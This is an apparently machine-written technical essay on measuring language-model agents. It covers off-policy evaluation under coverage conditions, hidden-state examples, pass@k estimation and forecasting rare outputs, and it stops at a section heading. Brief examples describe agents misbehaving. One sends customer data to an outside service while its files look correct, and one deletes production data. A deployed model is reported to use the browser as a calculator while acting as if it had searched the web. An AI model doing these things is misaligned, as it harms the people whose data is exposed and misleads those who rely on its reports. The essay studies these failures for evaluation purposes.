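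Errors in the fitted function can cancel. The function might overrate the first half of every logged run and underrate the second half by the same amount. All totals in the log would then match, but a target policy that combined an overrated first half with a different second half would look better than it is. A straightforward analysis rules this out only if the log covers the target's complete runs, so the analysis depends on the trajectory ratio.

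The Change of Trajectory Measure lemma of Jia and colleagues shows that merging states limits such errors. If the fitted rewards accumulate different errors along two routes to the same state, the total error can't be small for both, because the same continuations are possible after each. Small total errors in the log therefore force the accumulated error to be nearly the same along all routes into a frequently visited state. If the target policy passes through such states, its errors cancel too. Accumulated errors can still differ between routes into states that the behavior policy rarely visits, but the target policy visits those states at most *C* times as often as the behavior policy does, where *C* is the ordinary concentrability coefficient.

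With *n* runs of *H* steps and *R* candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated value is then at most, up to a constant factor,

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(R/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Final outcomes are thus as informative as step-by-step rewards, up to factors that are polynomial in the horizon. In the basic version, *C* has to be moderate for every policy the algorithm might choose. Jia and colleagues also give a pessimistic version that needs only coverage of the optimal policy.

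Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a simpler proof and a sharper bound. If *f* is the error of the fitted reward at one step, then

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\Big[\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le \Big(1+\sum_h \chi^2_h\Big)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{behavior}}\Big[\Big(\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where χ² is the variance of the occupancy ratio at step *h* under the behavior policy. For the ten edits, the first factor on the right is 5,111. If the fitted totals have a root-mean-square error of 0.001 on the logged runs, the target's value is off by at most 0.07. With the trajectory ratio in place of that factor, the limit would be 1.9, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

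Jia and colleagues point out that the lemma gives no advantage for text generated token by token, because each state can be reached by only one route. The same applies to the training method that Yuan and colleagues propose for language models, since they define the state as the whole text so far. In their experiments on mathematics problems, models trained with this method scored on average 1.3 percentage points higher than those trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But the method used fresh responses from the current model throughout training, so these results don't show how well it learns from poorly covered data.

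### When part of the state is hidden

In the editing example, the log shows which edits have been made, but often an agent can't see the relevant state. For instance, it may learn that a service is misconfigured only when a request fails. This is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes from step to step and the agent receives observations that depend on it. Using the history as the state is always valid, but coverage then depends on the trajectory ratio again. Zhang and Jiang therefore look for conditions on the hidden states, since there may be few of them even when there are many possible histories.

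#### Belief coverage

Given a model of the environment, a history determines a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state at that point. Belief coverage requires the logged histories to produce beliefs varied enough to separate the hidden states. Zhang and Jiang measure it by

$$b_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,b_{\text{target}},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}_{\text{behavior}}\big[b\,b^{\top}\big]$$

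where *b* is the belief after a logged history, written as a vector, and the target's vector is its average belief at the same step.

Suppose a service is either healthy or broken, and the target policy always reaches the healthy state. If half the logged histories show for certain that the service is healthy and the other half that it is broken, the coefficient is 2, the same as if the state were visible. If the probability that the service is healthy is 60% given half the histories and 40% given the other half, the coefficient is 26. If the probability is 50% given every history, the coefficient is infinite, because the log mixes the two states in the same proportion everywhere, so nobody can use it to separate their effects.

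#### Outcome coverage

The second condition concerns the logged futures that follow each hidden state. Since an evaluation method can't see the hidden state to look up the target's value there, it can instead assign numbers to the logged futures so that their average in each hidden state equals that value.

Suppose the target's value is 1 when the service is healthy and 0 when it is broken, and the next logged request succeeds 75% of the time when the service is healthy and 25% of the time when it is broken. Assigning 1.5 to a success and −0.5 to a failure makes the average equal the target's value in both cases. If the success rates are 51% and 49%, the assigned numbers have to be 25.5 and −24.5. The averages are still right, but averaging out the noise takes hundreds of times as many runs. Outcome coverage requires that the right averages can be obtained with numbers of moderate size.

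If both conditions hold, the estimation error is at most, up to a constant,

$$H^2\,(C_{\text{outcome}}+1)\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{belief}}\,C_{\text{action}}\,\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *C*<sub>action</sub> is the largest ratio for a single action and *K* measures the number of candidate functions, which must include suitable ones. No term multiplies ratios over the length of a run, and the number of possible observations doesn't appear.

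#### Policies that remember

This guarantee is for memoryless policies, which base each action only on the current observation, but a language model agent uses its whole context. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, show that a method can fail for such history-dependent policies even if it knows the environment perfectly. They construct two target policies that act differently only after one sequence of actions, which a random behavior policy produces with probability about 1/2^*H*. Both target policies always follow that sequence, and then one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. A method that looks up the target's action probabilities only for logged histories needs exponentially many runs to tell them apart.

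Anyone who has the language model can avoid this obstacle by computing its action probabilities after any history. One could fit a model of the environment to the log and run the target policy inside it. Zhang and Jiang prove that this takes only polynomially many runs if the behavior policy is memoryless, or if each observation on its own reveals enough about the hidden state. The result assumes that the candidate environment models include the right one, which is a strong assumption when the environment is a computer connected to the internet.

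The candidate models also have to use the short description. In another of their constructions, the true environment needs just one state per step until the end. A candidate that uses the whole action sequence as its state can reproduce this environment exactly, but another candidate with the same states is wrong only after one particular sequence. The log almost never contains that sequence, so it can't exclude the wrong model, and the estimate for a target policy that follows the sequence is badly wrong.

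One case remained open, where the behavior policy depends on its history and the hidden state becomes apparent only over several steps. Zhang and Jiang conjectured that no efficient method exists for this case, and Jajoo (2026) proved the conjecture in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*.

### The two-lane example

In Jajoo's construction, an agent moves forward in one of two lanes. At each step it can stay in its lane, take a gate into lane 0 or take a gate into lane 1. The lanes look identical to the agent until the end, when it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

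The two possible environments are identical except that continuing at the first step leads into lane 0 in the first and lane 1 in the second. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in the first environment and 3/4 in the second. Estimating the value to within 1/8 amounts to finding out which environment produced the log.

The behavior policy chooses its first action at random. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 until it takes a gate. Once it has taken one, it takes its most recent gate again with probability 2/3. In both cases, each of the other two actions has probability 1/6. The policy also chooses its last action at random, and that action is the only one with no effect.

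Any gate erases the effect of the first step. From then on the lane depends only on the last gate, and everything that follows has the same probabilities in both environments. A run therefore contains information about the target's value only if it has no gate at all, which happens with probability

$$p_H=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{H-2}$$

| Horizon | Share of informative runs | Runs needed for 90% reliability |
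|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 |
| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

At every horizon in the table, the required log contains between six and seven informative runs on average. If one could run the target policy itself, every run would be informative, so seven runs would be enough at any horizon.

The required number of runs grows in proportion to (3/2)^*H* for every possible method, even one with unlimited computation and complete knowledge of the two candidate environments and both policies. The best method simply discards every run with a gate and checks whether more than half of the rest earned the reward. Jajoo simulated it on 512 datasets per horizon, each of the size given in the table, and it failed on 8.6% to 10.2% of them, which matches the calculation.

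#### Why the coverage conditions miss the problem

By the usual measures, coverage in this log is good. The behavior policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 after every history. At each step after the first, each lane contains at least a third of the logged runs, and the target's lane contains more than half. So the concentrability coefficient over lanes and actions stays below 12 at any horizon, while the trajectory ratio is over 22,000 at horizon 24. Jajoo proves that the belief coverage constant is at most 3. The two versions of outcome coverage have limits of 35/9 and 9. None of these limits depends on the horizon.

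The outcome condition holds for a misleading reason: the behavior policy tends to repeat its last gate, so its next action is a good indication of its current lane. This information comes from the policy's memory, not the environment, and doesn't help determine where the first step led. If the behavior policy had no memory and chose every action at random, the current lane would affect only the final reward, and only in runs with no further gate. The outcome constant would then grow exponentially and reveal the problem.

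The lane fully describes the environment's state, but not the process that produced the log. In the environment where the first step leads into lane 0, an agent can reach lane 0 on that step either by continuing or by taking the gate into it. The behavior policy then continues with probability 2/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Adding the policy's memory to the state corrects this, but one of the resulting states is "no gate so far". Coverage is then exponentially bad, because the target policy is always in that state and the behavior policy is in it with exponentially small probability.

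#### What carries over to language model agents

A language model's next action also depends on its earlier ones, since they are in its context. Suppose an old agent often resets a project's configuration to the defaults, while a new agent keeps the configuration it finds. The old agent's log may contain many runs with working configurations and many with broken ones, but only the runs without a reset are evidence of how the original configuration performs over a whole task. If the old agent has a one-third chance of resetting at each turn, only about one run in 600 million goes 50 turns without a reset.

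For the exponential result to hold, the behavior policy only has to remember which gate it took last, if any. Language models can easily keep track of much more. So for language model agents, good coverage of the environment's states doesn't guarantee that a moderate number of logged runs is enough, even when the belief and outcome conditions also hold.

Typical agent tasks may be easier than the two-lane example, which depends on the agent learning nothing about its lane until the end. When Jajoo revealed the lane after the first step and left the behavior policy unchanged, four runs were enough at every horizon. Real agents receive tool results at every turn, and an old agent that printed the configuration file before resetting it would have recorded much of what the new agent's evaluator needs to know. Jajoo's result also assumes a fixed log, and a few runs of the new agent would solve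 the problem. The theorem doesn't establish how often agent logs resemble the two-lane example, so that has to be measured.

### Similar beliefs and short memories

Positive results need assumptions that exclude such cases. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, merge histories that lead to similar beliefs, even if the histories look very different. They measure the distance between two beliefs by adding up the differences in probability over all hidden states. Coverage then has to hold only for groups of nearby beliefs, and there may be far fewer groups than histories. In the cases Zhu and Lu compare, merging never makes the best achievable coverage worse.

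This requires the policy to act similarly and earn similar future rewards when its beliefs are similar. The reward condition is plausible for good policies, because the value of an optimal policy can't change abruptly with the belief. The action condition is doubtful for a language model. Even when two histories imply exactly the same belief about the hidden state, the model may respond differently because one contains an angry user message or a longer error log.

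Merging histories introduces an error proportional to the size of the groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step, and stability constants of 1 for the policy and 10 for the value, Zhu and Lu's bound on this error is 410 times the radius of a group. The total discounted reward is at most 10, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a radius of about 0.0024. Two histories that imply a 50% and a 51% chance of a hidden fault would then be in different groups. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee allows very little merging. The number of groups can also grow exponentially with the number of hidden states, so the approach suits environments whose relevant hidden state is simple.

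Zhu and Lu also consider policies that forget quickly, meaning that their action probabilities depend almost entirely on the last few steps. Coverage then has to hold only for combinations of a hidden state and a short window of recent steps. If each step has ten possible combinations of action and observation, there are 10^50 histories of 50 steps but only 100,000 windows of five steps. One of the evaluation methods they analyze requires only the policies to forget quickly, so the environment can have a long memory.

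Their guarantees also improve slowly with more data. Halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many runs under the conditions of their example for nearby beliefs, and 16 times as many for fast-forgetting policies. An ordinary average needs only four times as many.

Language model agents don't obviously forget. A task's opening instructions matter until the end, and a plan written in the second turn may determine an action in the fortieth. A harness can impose forgetting by deleting old tool results, but if it replaces them with a summary, the summary still carries information from them forward. The policy in the two-lane example never forgets its last gate. Jajoo shows that, for any fixed window, a long enough run can contain histories that match throughout the window but leave the agent in different lanes, or in the same lane with different probabilities for its next action.

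### Merging by answer or by meaning

For tasks in which only the result counts, one can ignore the path completely. Chen and colleagues suggest this for mathematical reasoning. They split a response into its reasoning and its final answer, and define an answer-level coverage profile that compares only the probabilities of the answers:

$$\text{Cov}^{\text{ans}}_N(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{ans}}\mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{ans}}\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

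In the earlier example of a prompt with ten correct proofs, a reference that always writes the same proof has a ratio of 100 for the complete response. If all ten proofs reach the same answer, and no other response does, the ratio for the answer is only 10. If the verifier checks only the answer, the smaller ratio is the one that matters for Best-of-N.

The answer-level profile can be larger than the profile for complete responses at the same N, although Chen and colleagues state that it never is. Suppose the reference reaches an answer by two derivations, each with probability 40%, and the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 1%. If the model has no other way to reach that answer, the ratios are 1.6 and 40 for the two responses and about 3.1 for the answer. At N = 2, the profile for complete responses is 40% and the answer-level profile is 80%. However, the answer-level profile at N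 is at most twice the response-level profile at N/2, so merging responses that share an answer can't make coverage much worse.

For an agent, the final state of the files could serve as the answer. In the editing example, both policies always finish with the same files, so the ratio is 1 instead of 3,628,800. But the steps an agent takes can have other effects. One agent may repair a program, and another may produce the same files after sending a customer's data to an outside service. If the success criterion depends only on the files, the two runs count as equal. A safer definition of the answer would include every lasting effect, which requires listing the effects that matter.

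Chen and colleagues also propose "semantic" coverage as a topic for future work, but they don't define it. Their profile depends on the model only through the probabilities it assigns, and they want a notion that accounts for the representations it has learned. A natural version would merge texts that the model represents in similar ways, such as different wordings of the same comment. This could remove the very large ratios that arise when two agents issue identical commands with different explanations.

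Similar texts can have very different consequences, however. Suppose an agent runs the same cleanup command in every task. The old agent ran it on a test database 99% of the time and on the production database 1% of the time. The new agent runs it on each database half the time. The command is harmless on the test database, for a reward of 1, and destroys data in production, for a reward of 0. If the representation barely distinguishes the two databases and a method merges them, the coverage ratio is 1 and the estimated value of the new agent is 0.99. Its true value is 0.5. Without merging, the ratio for production is 50, a sign that the log contains little evidence about half of what the new agent does. Merging hides this lack of evidence and introduces an error that more data from the old agent will not remove.

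One could test the merger by comparing outcomes on the two databases. But a log of 50 runs has a 61% chance of containing no production runs, and such evidence becomes scarcer as the new agent departs further from the old one. When the log has too little data for this test, merging needs some other justification, such as knowing that edits to separate files don't affect each other.

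## Can an agent's coverage be measured by sampling?

Most measures of coverage compare the model with the data distribution, whose probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general. Cross-entropy is easy to estimate from held-out text, but it is the sum of the KL divergence and the text's own unpredictability, which is also unknown. A cross-entropy of 500 nats per response could come from a perfect model of very unpredictable text or from a terrible model of very predictable text.

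The concentrability coefficient is usually defined in terms of the best policy, so computing it requires knowing the policy one is trying to find. Steier recommends substitutes such as leverage scores, which are high for actions whose features are rare in the log. The usefulness of these scores depends on the features. In the earlier example of the cleanup command, the scores would give no warning if the features barely distinguished the test database from the production database.

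An agent's success probability *p* is easier to measure, because anyone with the agent, its environment and a verifier can run the agent repeatedly and count its successes. Some shortcuts estimate *p* from the model's probabilities instead of new runs.

### Scoring a run that someone already has

If an engineer has one run that solves the task, a single pass through the network is enough to compute the model's probability of writing exactly that run. If the tools are deterministic, this probability is a lower limit on *p*, because the agent may also succeed in other ways. Its inverse is then an upper limit on the average number of attempts needed to succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this shortcut in most of the experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and point out that it misses answers with the same content in a different word order.

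The probability of a single successful run is a very loose lower bound on the agent's success rate when the run is long. If a successful run contains 5,000 tokens of the agent's own text, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole run has a probability of about 10^−229, even if the agent solves the task a third of the time. When tools respond randomly, the product of the action probabilities need not be a lower bound. Suppose a server reports error A or error B with equal probability, and the agent always fixes A in the same way and never fixes B. The product for the successful run is 1, but the agent succeeds only half the time.

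If success means giving one known short answer, a better method than counting correct answers is to sample the reasoning, compute the probability of the correct answer after each sample, and average these probabilities. The average is an unbiased estimate of the answer's probability and is never less precise than the estimate from counting.

In distillation, the reference distribution is itself a model, the teacher. One can sample responses from the teacher, compute each one's probability under teacher and student, and count how often the teacher's probability is at least N times the student's. If this happens for 20 of 1,000 responses, the estimated profile at N is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The same method works for agents. The teacher acts in the environment and the student's network scores the teacher's actions, so the student doesn't have to run. The unknown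 probabilities of the tool results cancel in the ratio. But this measures how well the student covers one teacher, including its failures and wording habits, so a student that solves the tasks differently can score very badly.

### A tournament between checkpoints

Developers often need only to choose among a few saved versions of a model. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for this. It takes *n* held-out responses from the data distribution and gives each candidate the score

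$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{i:\frac{\pi'(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}\ge N\Big\}\Big|$$

where π′ runs over all the candidates. The score is the largest share of responses that any one rival makes at least N times as likely as the candidate does. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

In the earlier example of a model class that can't express the true distribution, maximum likelihood chose a model with a 1,000-fold error on one prompt in 200 over a second model with small errors on nearly every prompt. In a tournament with N = 100, the first model scores about 0.25%, because the second is far better on half of the responses to those rare prompts. The second model scores 0, so it wins. But the sample has to include at least one of those responses, which make up only one in 400 of all responses.

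With *m* candidates, the winner satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ, up to constant factors, for any *a* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Cov}_{N^{1+a}}(\text{winner}) \;\lesssim\; \min_{\pi}\,\text{Cov}_{N^{a}}(\pi)+\frac{1}{N^{1-a}}+\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{n}$$

Call the candidate with the best coverage the favorite. Suppose a rival makes a response at least N times as likely as the favorite does. Then either the data distribution makes it at least N^*a* times as likely as the favorite does, or the rival makes it at least N^(1−*a*) times as likely as the data distribution does. The first case is rare if the favorite covers the data well. The second is rare among responses drawn from the data because the rival's probabilities add up to one. The favorite's score is therefore low, and the winner's score can't be higher. This means the favorite seldom makes a response N times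 as likely as the winner does, so the winner's coverage can't be much worse.

For N = 10,000 and *a* = 1/4, suppose the favorite undercovers 1% of responses by a factor of at least 10. Apart from sampling error, the winner then undercovers at most about 2% of responses by a factor of at least 100,000. This guarantee is weak for anyone limited to 1,000 draws, but it doesn't require any candidate to match the data distribution. A second version of the tournament also uses responses generated by the candidates and removes the middle term, but it requires one candidate to be within a factor of N^*a* of the data distribution on every possible response.

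In the path-finding experiments, the tournament picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. But its scores only rank the candidates against each other, so if all of them miss the same skill, all their scores can be zero.

### Counting successes

If *c* of *n* independent runs succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

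The unbiased estimate of pass@*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that include a success. With 2 successes in 64 runs, the estimate of pass@8 is 23.6%. Using the observed rate of 2/64 as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^8 gives 22.4%. This simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average because the curve flattens as *p* grows. Zhai and colleagues use the unbiased formula for their 64 runs per question.

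An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. At *k* = 64, the formula gives a task 1 if any of its 64 runs succeeded and 0 otherwise, even when the true value is in between. For example, the true value is 63.5% for an agent that succeeds once in 64 runs on average. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the formula exists only for *k* up to *n*. No other unbiased formula could avoid this limit, because the average of anything computed from *n* runs is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, and pass@k is a polynomial of degree *k*. For the same reason, no fixed number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of 1/*p*, which isn't a polynomial. If the agent is run until it succeeds, the number of runs averages exactly 1/*p*, but on an impossible task the runs never end.

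### No success in 64 runs

An agent with success probability *p* fails 64 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^64. This probability is 5% when *p* = 4.6%, so 4.6% is the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* after 64 failures. At that limit, a success takes about 22 attempts on average, so the runs show only that the true average is at least about 22, and it could be 30, a million or infinite.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on *p* | Average attempts per success, at least | Chance of this result if *p* is 1% |
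|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 | 90% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 22 | 53% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 101 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 334 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,339 | practically zero |

Zhai and colleagues count a question as outside an agent's capability if the agent fails it in all 64 runs. But an agent that solves a question once in 100 runs on average would fail all 64 more than half the time. Their base model failed every run on 23 of 100 questions, and some of those may be hard for the model but within its capability.

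The 23 questions shouldn't be pooled to estimate their average success rate, because they were grouped only after the results showed no successes on them. Pooling them would give 1,472 failures in a row and an upper limit of 0.2%, which could be far too low. If the agent had a 2% chance on each of the 100 questions, about 27 of them would still show no success in 64 runs, and pooling those would give a limit of about a tenth of the true rate. Pooling is valid only for a group of tasks that the experimenter chose in advance, or for new runs on the 23 questions.

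### Why the average over tasks is unstable

Run coverage averages 1/*p* over tasks, so the least certain estimates have the most influence. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, so its true coverage is 20, and each task is run 64 times. A task with one success gets an estimate of 64, and a task with five gets 13. Each task has a 3.8% chance of no successes, which makes its estimate infinite. There is a 98% chance that this happens to at least one task, and the estimated average is then infinite too.

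If an agent fails every run on even one task, the data put no upper bound on its average inverse success probability, and more runs on the other tasks don't help. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 99 tasks and fails all 64 runs on the last. The data are compatible with an average of 2.2, but also with 10,002, which is the average if the last task's success probability is one in a million.

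A common remedy is to adjust the counts. To keep their comparisons of rates finite, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add 0.5 to each count of events and 1 to each count of trials. For 0 successes in 64 runs, this gives a rate of 0.77% and an inverse of 130. The adjustment is harmless when comparing rates, but here the 130 comes from the added half success, not from anything the agent did.

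It's better to estimate something that a single task can't dominate, such as the share of tasks with a success probability of at most 1/N. Another option is the average number of attempts in a search that gives up after N, which is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

for each task and never exceeds N. With 64 runs per task, one can estimate it without bias for N up to 64. Both measures leave open how the unsolved tasks would respond to a much longer search.

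### Extrapolating to rare outcomes

Researchers have looked for regularities across tasks that would help them predict the results of longer searches. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) study one in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single task, the chance that all *k* attempts fail falls exponentially with *k*. But when the success rate is averaged over a benchmark, its negative logarithm often falls only as a power of *k*, roughly *k*^(−*b*). They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens when the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). In that case, a few very hard tasks remain unsolved at every stage of the search.

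With such a density, the average of 1/*p* is infinite whenever *b* is at most 1, and so is run coverage, even if no task is impossible. For example, *b* = 1 if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with 99 attempts per task would then solve 99% of the tasks, but its run coverage would still be infinite.

Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the observed success rates and use it to predict the exponent. They can't tell apart success probabilities below one divided by the number of samples, so they match only the number of tasks in that range, and the distribution's shape there still depends on the form they chose to fit. In tests on synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the logarithms.

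Kazdan and colleagues found that this method underestimates pass@k for large *k*. They instead fit a beta distribution directly to the counts and give each new run to a task with the fewest successes so far. They tested their own method on programming contests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the ground truth. For *k* between 10 and 1,000, it gave the most accurate predictions of the three methods. The straight-line fit sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

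The beta distribution gives no weight to tasks with a success probability of exactly zero, so the method predicts that every task is eventually solved. This is questionable for agents, which may lack a permission or tool that a task requires. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures. Finally, it can't reliably estimate the average of 1/*p*. If the second beta parameter is 1, a first parameter of 1.01 gives an average of 101 and 0.99 gives an infinite average, although both predict that about 1% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts.

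#### Forecasting the most extreme prompt

Jones and colleagues study the opposite end of the distribution. They use a small sample of prompts to forecast how likely the most susceptible prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output. For each prompt they compute the score −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the probability of the output. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to smaller shares. If the most susceptible prompt has a probability of 10^−9 among 100 prompts and 10^−6 among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Extending the line shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10^−4 for 10,000 prompts and about 0.2% for 100,000.

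The forecasts extrapolated from between 100 and 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the most susceptible prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. In a smaller experiment, any output containing the relevant information counted, and the typical error with 100 or 500 samples per prompt was a factor of 1.5. That task was easier because such outputs were common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

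The forecast can help predict whether any of 100,000 users will get a certain output. It doesn't show how long an agent would need for its hardest tasks, because the fit uses only the prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues also varied only the number of prompts, not the kind.

#### Making rare outcomes more common

Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to sample rare outcomes more often and then correct for the oversampling. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models fail on school mathematics problems that they almost always solve. Plain sampling would need about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10%. The researchers instead generate about 100,000 versions of a problem by changing its names and numbers, learn which values tend to cause failures, and sample those more often. They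 then weight each failure by the probability of that version under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

Kim and colleagues measured failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%, using up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The gain depends on how concentrated the failures are. If 5% of a problem's versions cause 80% of the failures, and failures are otherwise evenly spread, the best choice of sampling rates reduces the number of runs by a factor of only 2.5. If 1% of the versions cause 99% of the failures, the factor is 25. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The procedure needs some failures to start from, and they left out the combinations of model and problem that had too few.

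Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) keep the prompt fixed and sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the rare output more often. They then multiply each result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. With 500 samples they could estimate rates near one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. One could estimate the rate of an agent's rare successes the same way, by sampling from a more capable version. However, the paper tests only single responses. Over many turns the ratios multiply into a trajectory ratio, whose variance can grow exponentially.

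A third approach breaks a rare event into steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They keep the most extreme part of a sample, such as the top tenth, generate variations of those prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, three rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. In some cases, as few as 200 evaluations were enough, without access to the model's internals. The method needs a graded score, so applying it to an agent's successes would require a measure of partial progress instead of a final pass or fail. The probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

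### What open-ended use adds

All these methods depend on being able to draw tasks from the relevant distribution. Even a single task may be hard to define, because the result may depend on how the task is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. If an agent's success depends on wording to a similar degree, thousands of runs on one version of a task are less informative than a few runs on each of many versions.

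Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran a test closer to real use. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in those responses to forecast the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Rates also drifted during a single model's deployment, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

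The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the habit of using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues resampled the same model on its own conversations, which let them trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

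Researchers used a language model to simulate tool results for coding agents. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, another model could not tell the simulated run from a real one. This is encouraging for estimating how an agent behaves, but less so for estimating success, because a simulated test result can look realistic and still be wrong about whether the repair works. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents with synthetic responses in place of tools that change data. The tests therefore don't cover side effects or lasting changes to accounts.

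Verifiers cause a different kind of error. If a verifier accepts 1% of failed runs, an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 runs appears to succeed 1.1% of the time, and its estimated number of attempts is 91 instead of 1,000. An impossible task would appear to take 100 attempts. More runs make these estimates more precise but don't correct them. The verifier accepts few runs in such cases, so a person can check every accepted run, but finding the successes it wrongly rejected would mean checking all the rejected runs too.

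The number of runs required limits what sampling can show about the hardest tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a success. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 500 hours of agent time for one task, and each run needs a fresh copy of the environment.

Those copies also have to vary as the real environment does. Suppose the agent needs a website that is broken on half of all days, and it succeeds in 20% of runs on the other days. Its overall success rate is 10%. Someone who makes all 64 runs on a day when the website is broken will see no success and conclude that the rate is below 4.6%. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they share the day's conditions and amount to little more than one observation of the website. Spreading the runs over several weeks would correct this, as long as the website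 isn't redesigned in the meantime.

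## Does reinforcement learning stay within what the base model covers?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's chance of solving a task on each attempt, which drawing more samples can't do. After training, the model might always solve a task that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. Researchers disagree about whether training can also teach the model to solve tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds. Good coverage in the base model doesn't guarantee that training will make use of it.

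### Why rare successes give little signal

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, draws responses from the current model and moves the weights in the direction

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

averaged over the batch. Each response makes the model more likely to repeat it, in proportion to its reward. If only correct responses earn a reward, a batch without one gives a gradient of exactly zero, as Huang and colleagues point out in their work on policy optimization. GRPO compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt, so a group of failures teaches it nothing. With a success probability of 0.001 and groups of 16, only 1.6% of groups contain a success.

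Larger batches solve only part of the problem. If training can adjust only the log odds of a correct response, the exact gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny when successes are rare, even if the batch is large enough to estimate it perfectly. With a learning rate of 1, it takes about 13 steps to raise *p* from 10% to 50%, and about 1,000 steps to raise it from 0.1% to 50%. For small *p*, the number of steps is roughly 1/*p*, which is also the average number of responses a search must draw to find a correct one.

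Some limits apply to more than one algorithm. According to Huang and colleagues, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of responses an algorithm must sample when training with a KL penalty has a lower bound that depends on the base model's coverage. They count samples separately from requests for a reward, and the two counts can differ a lot. If the reward depends on a few known features, an algorithm may learn what a good response looks like from a handful of scored responses but still need many more samples before the model produces one.

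### Experiments that vary the starting probability

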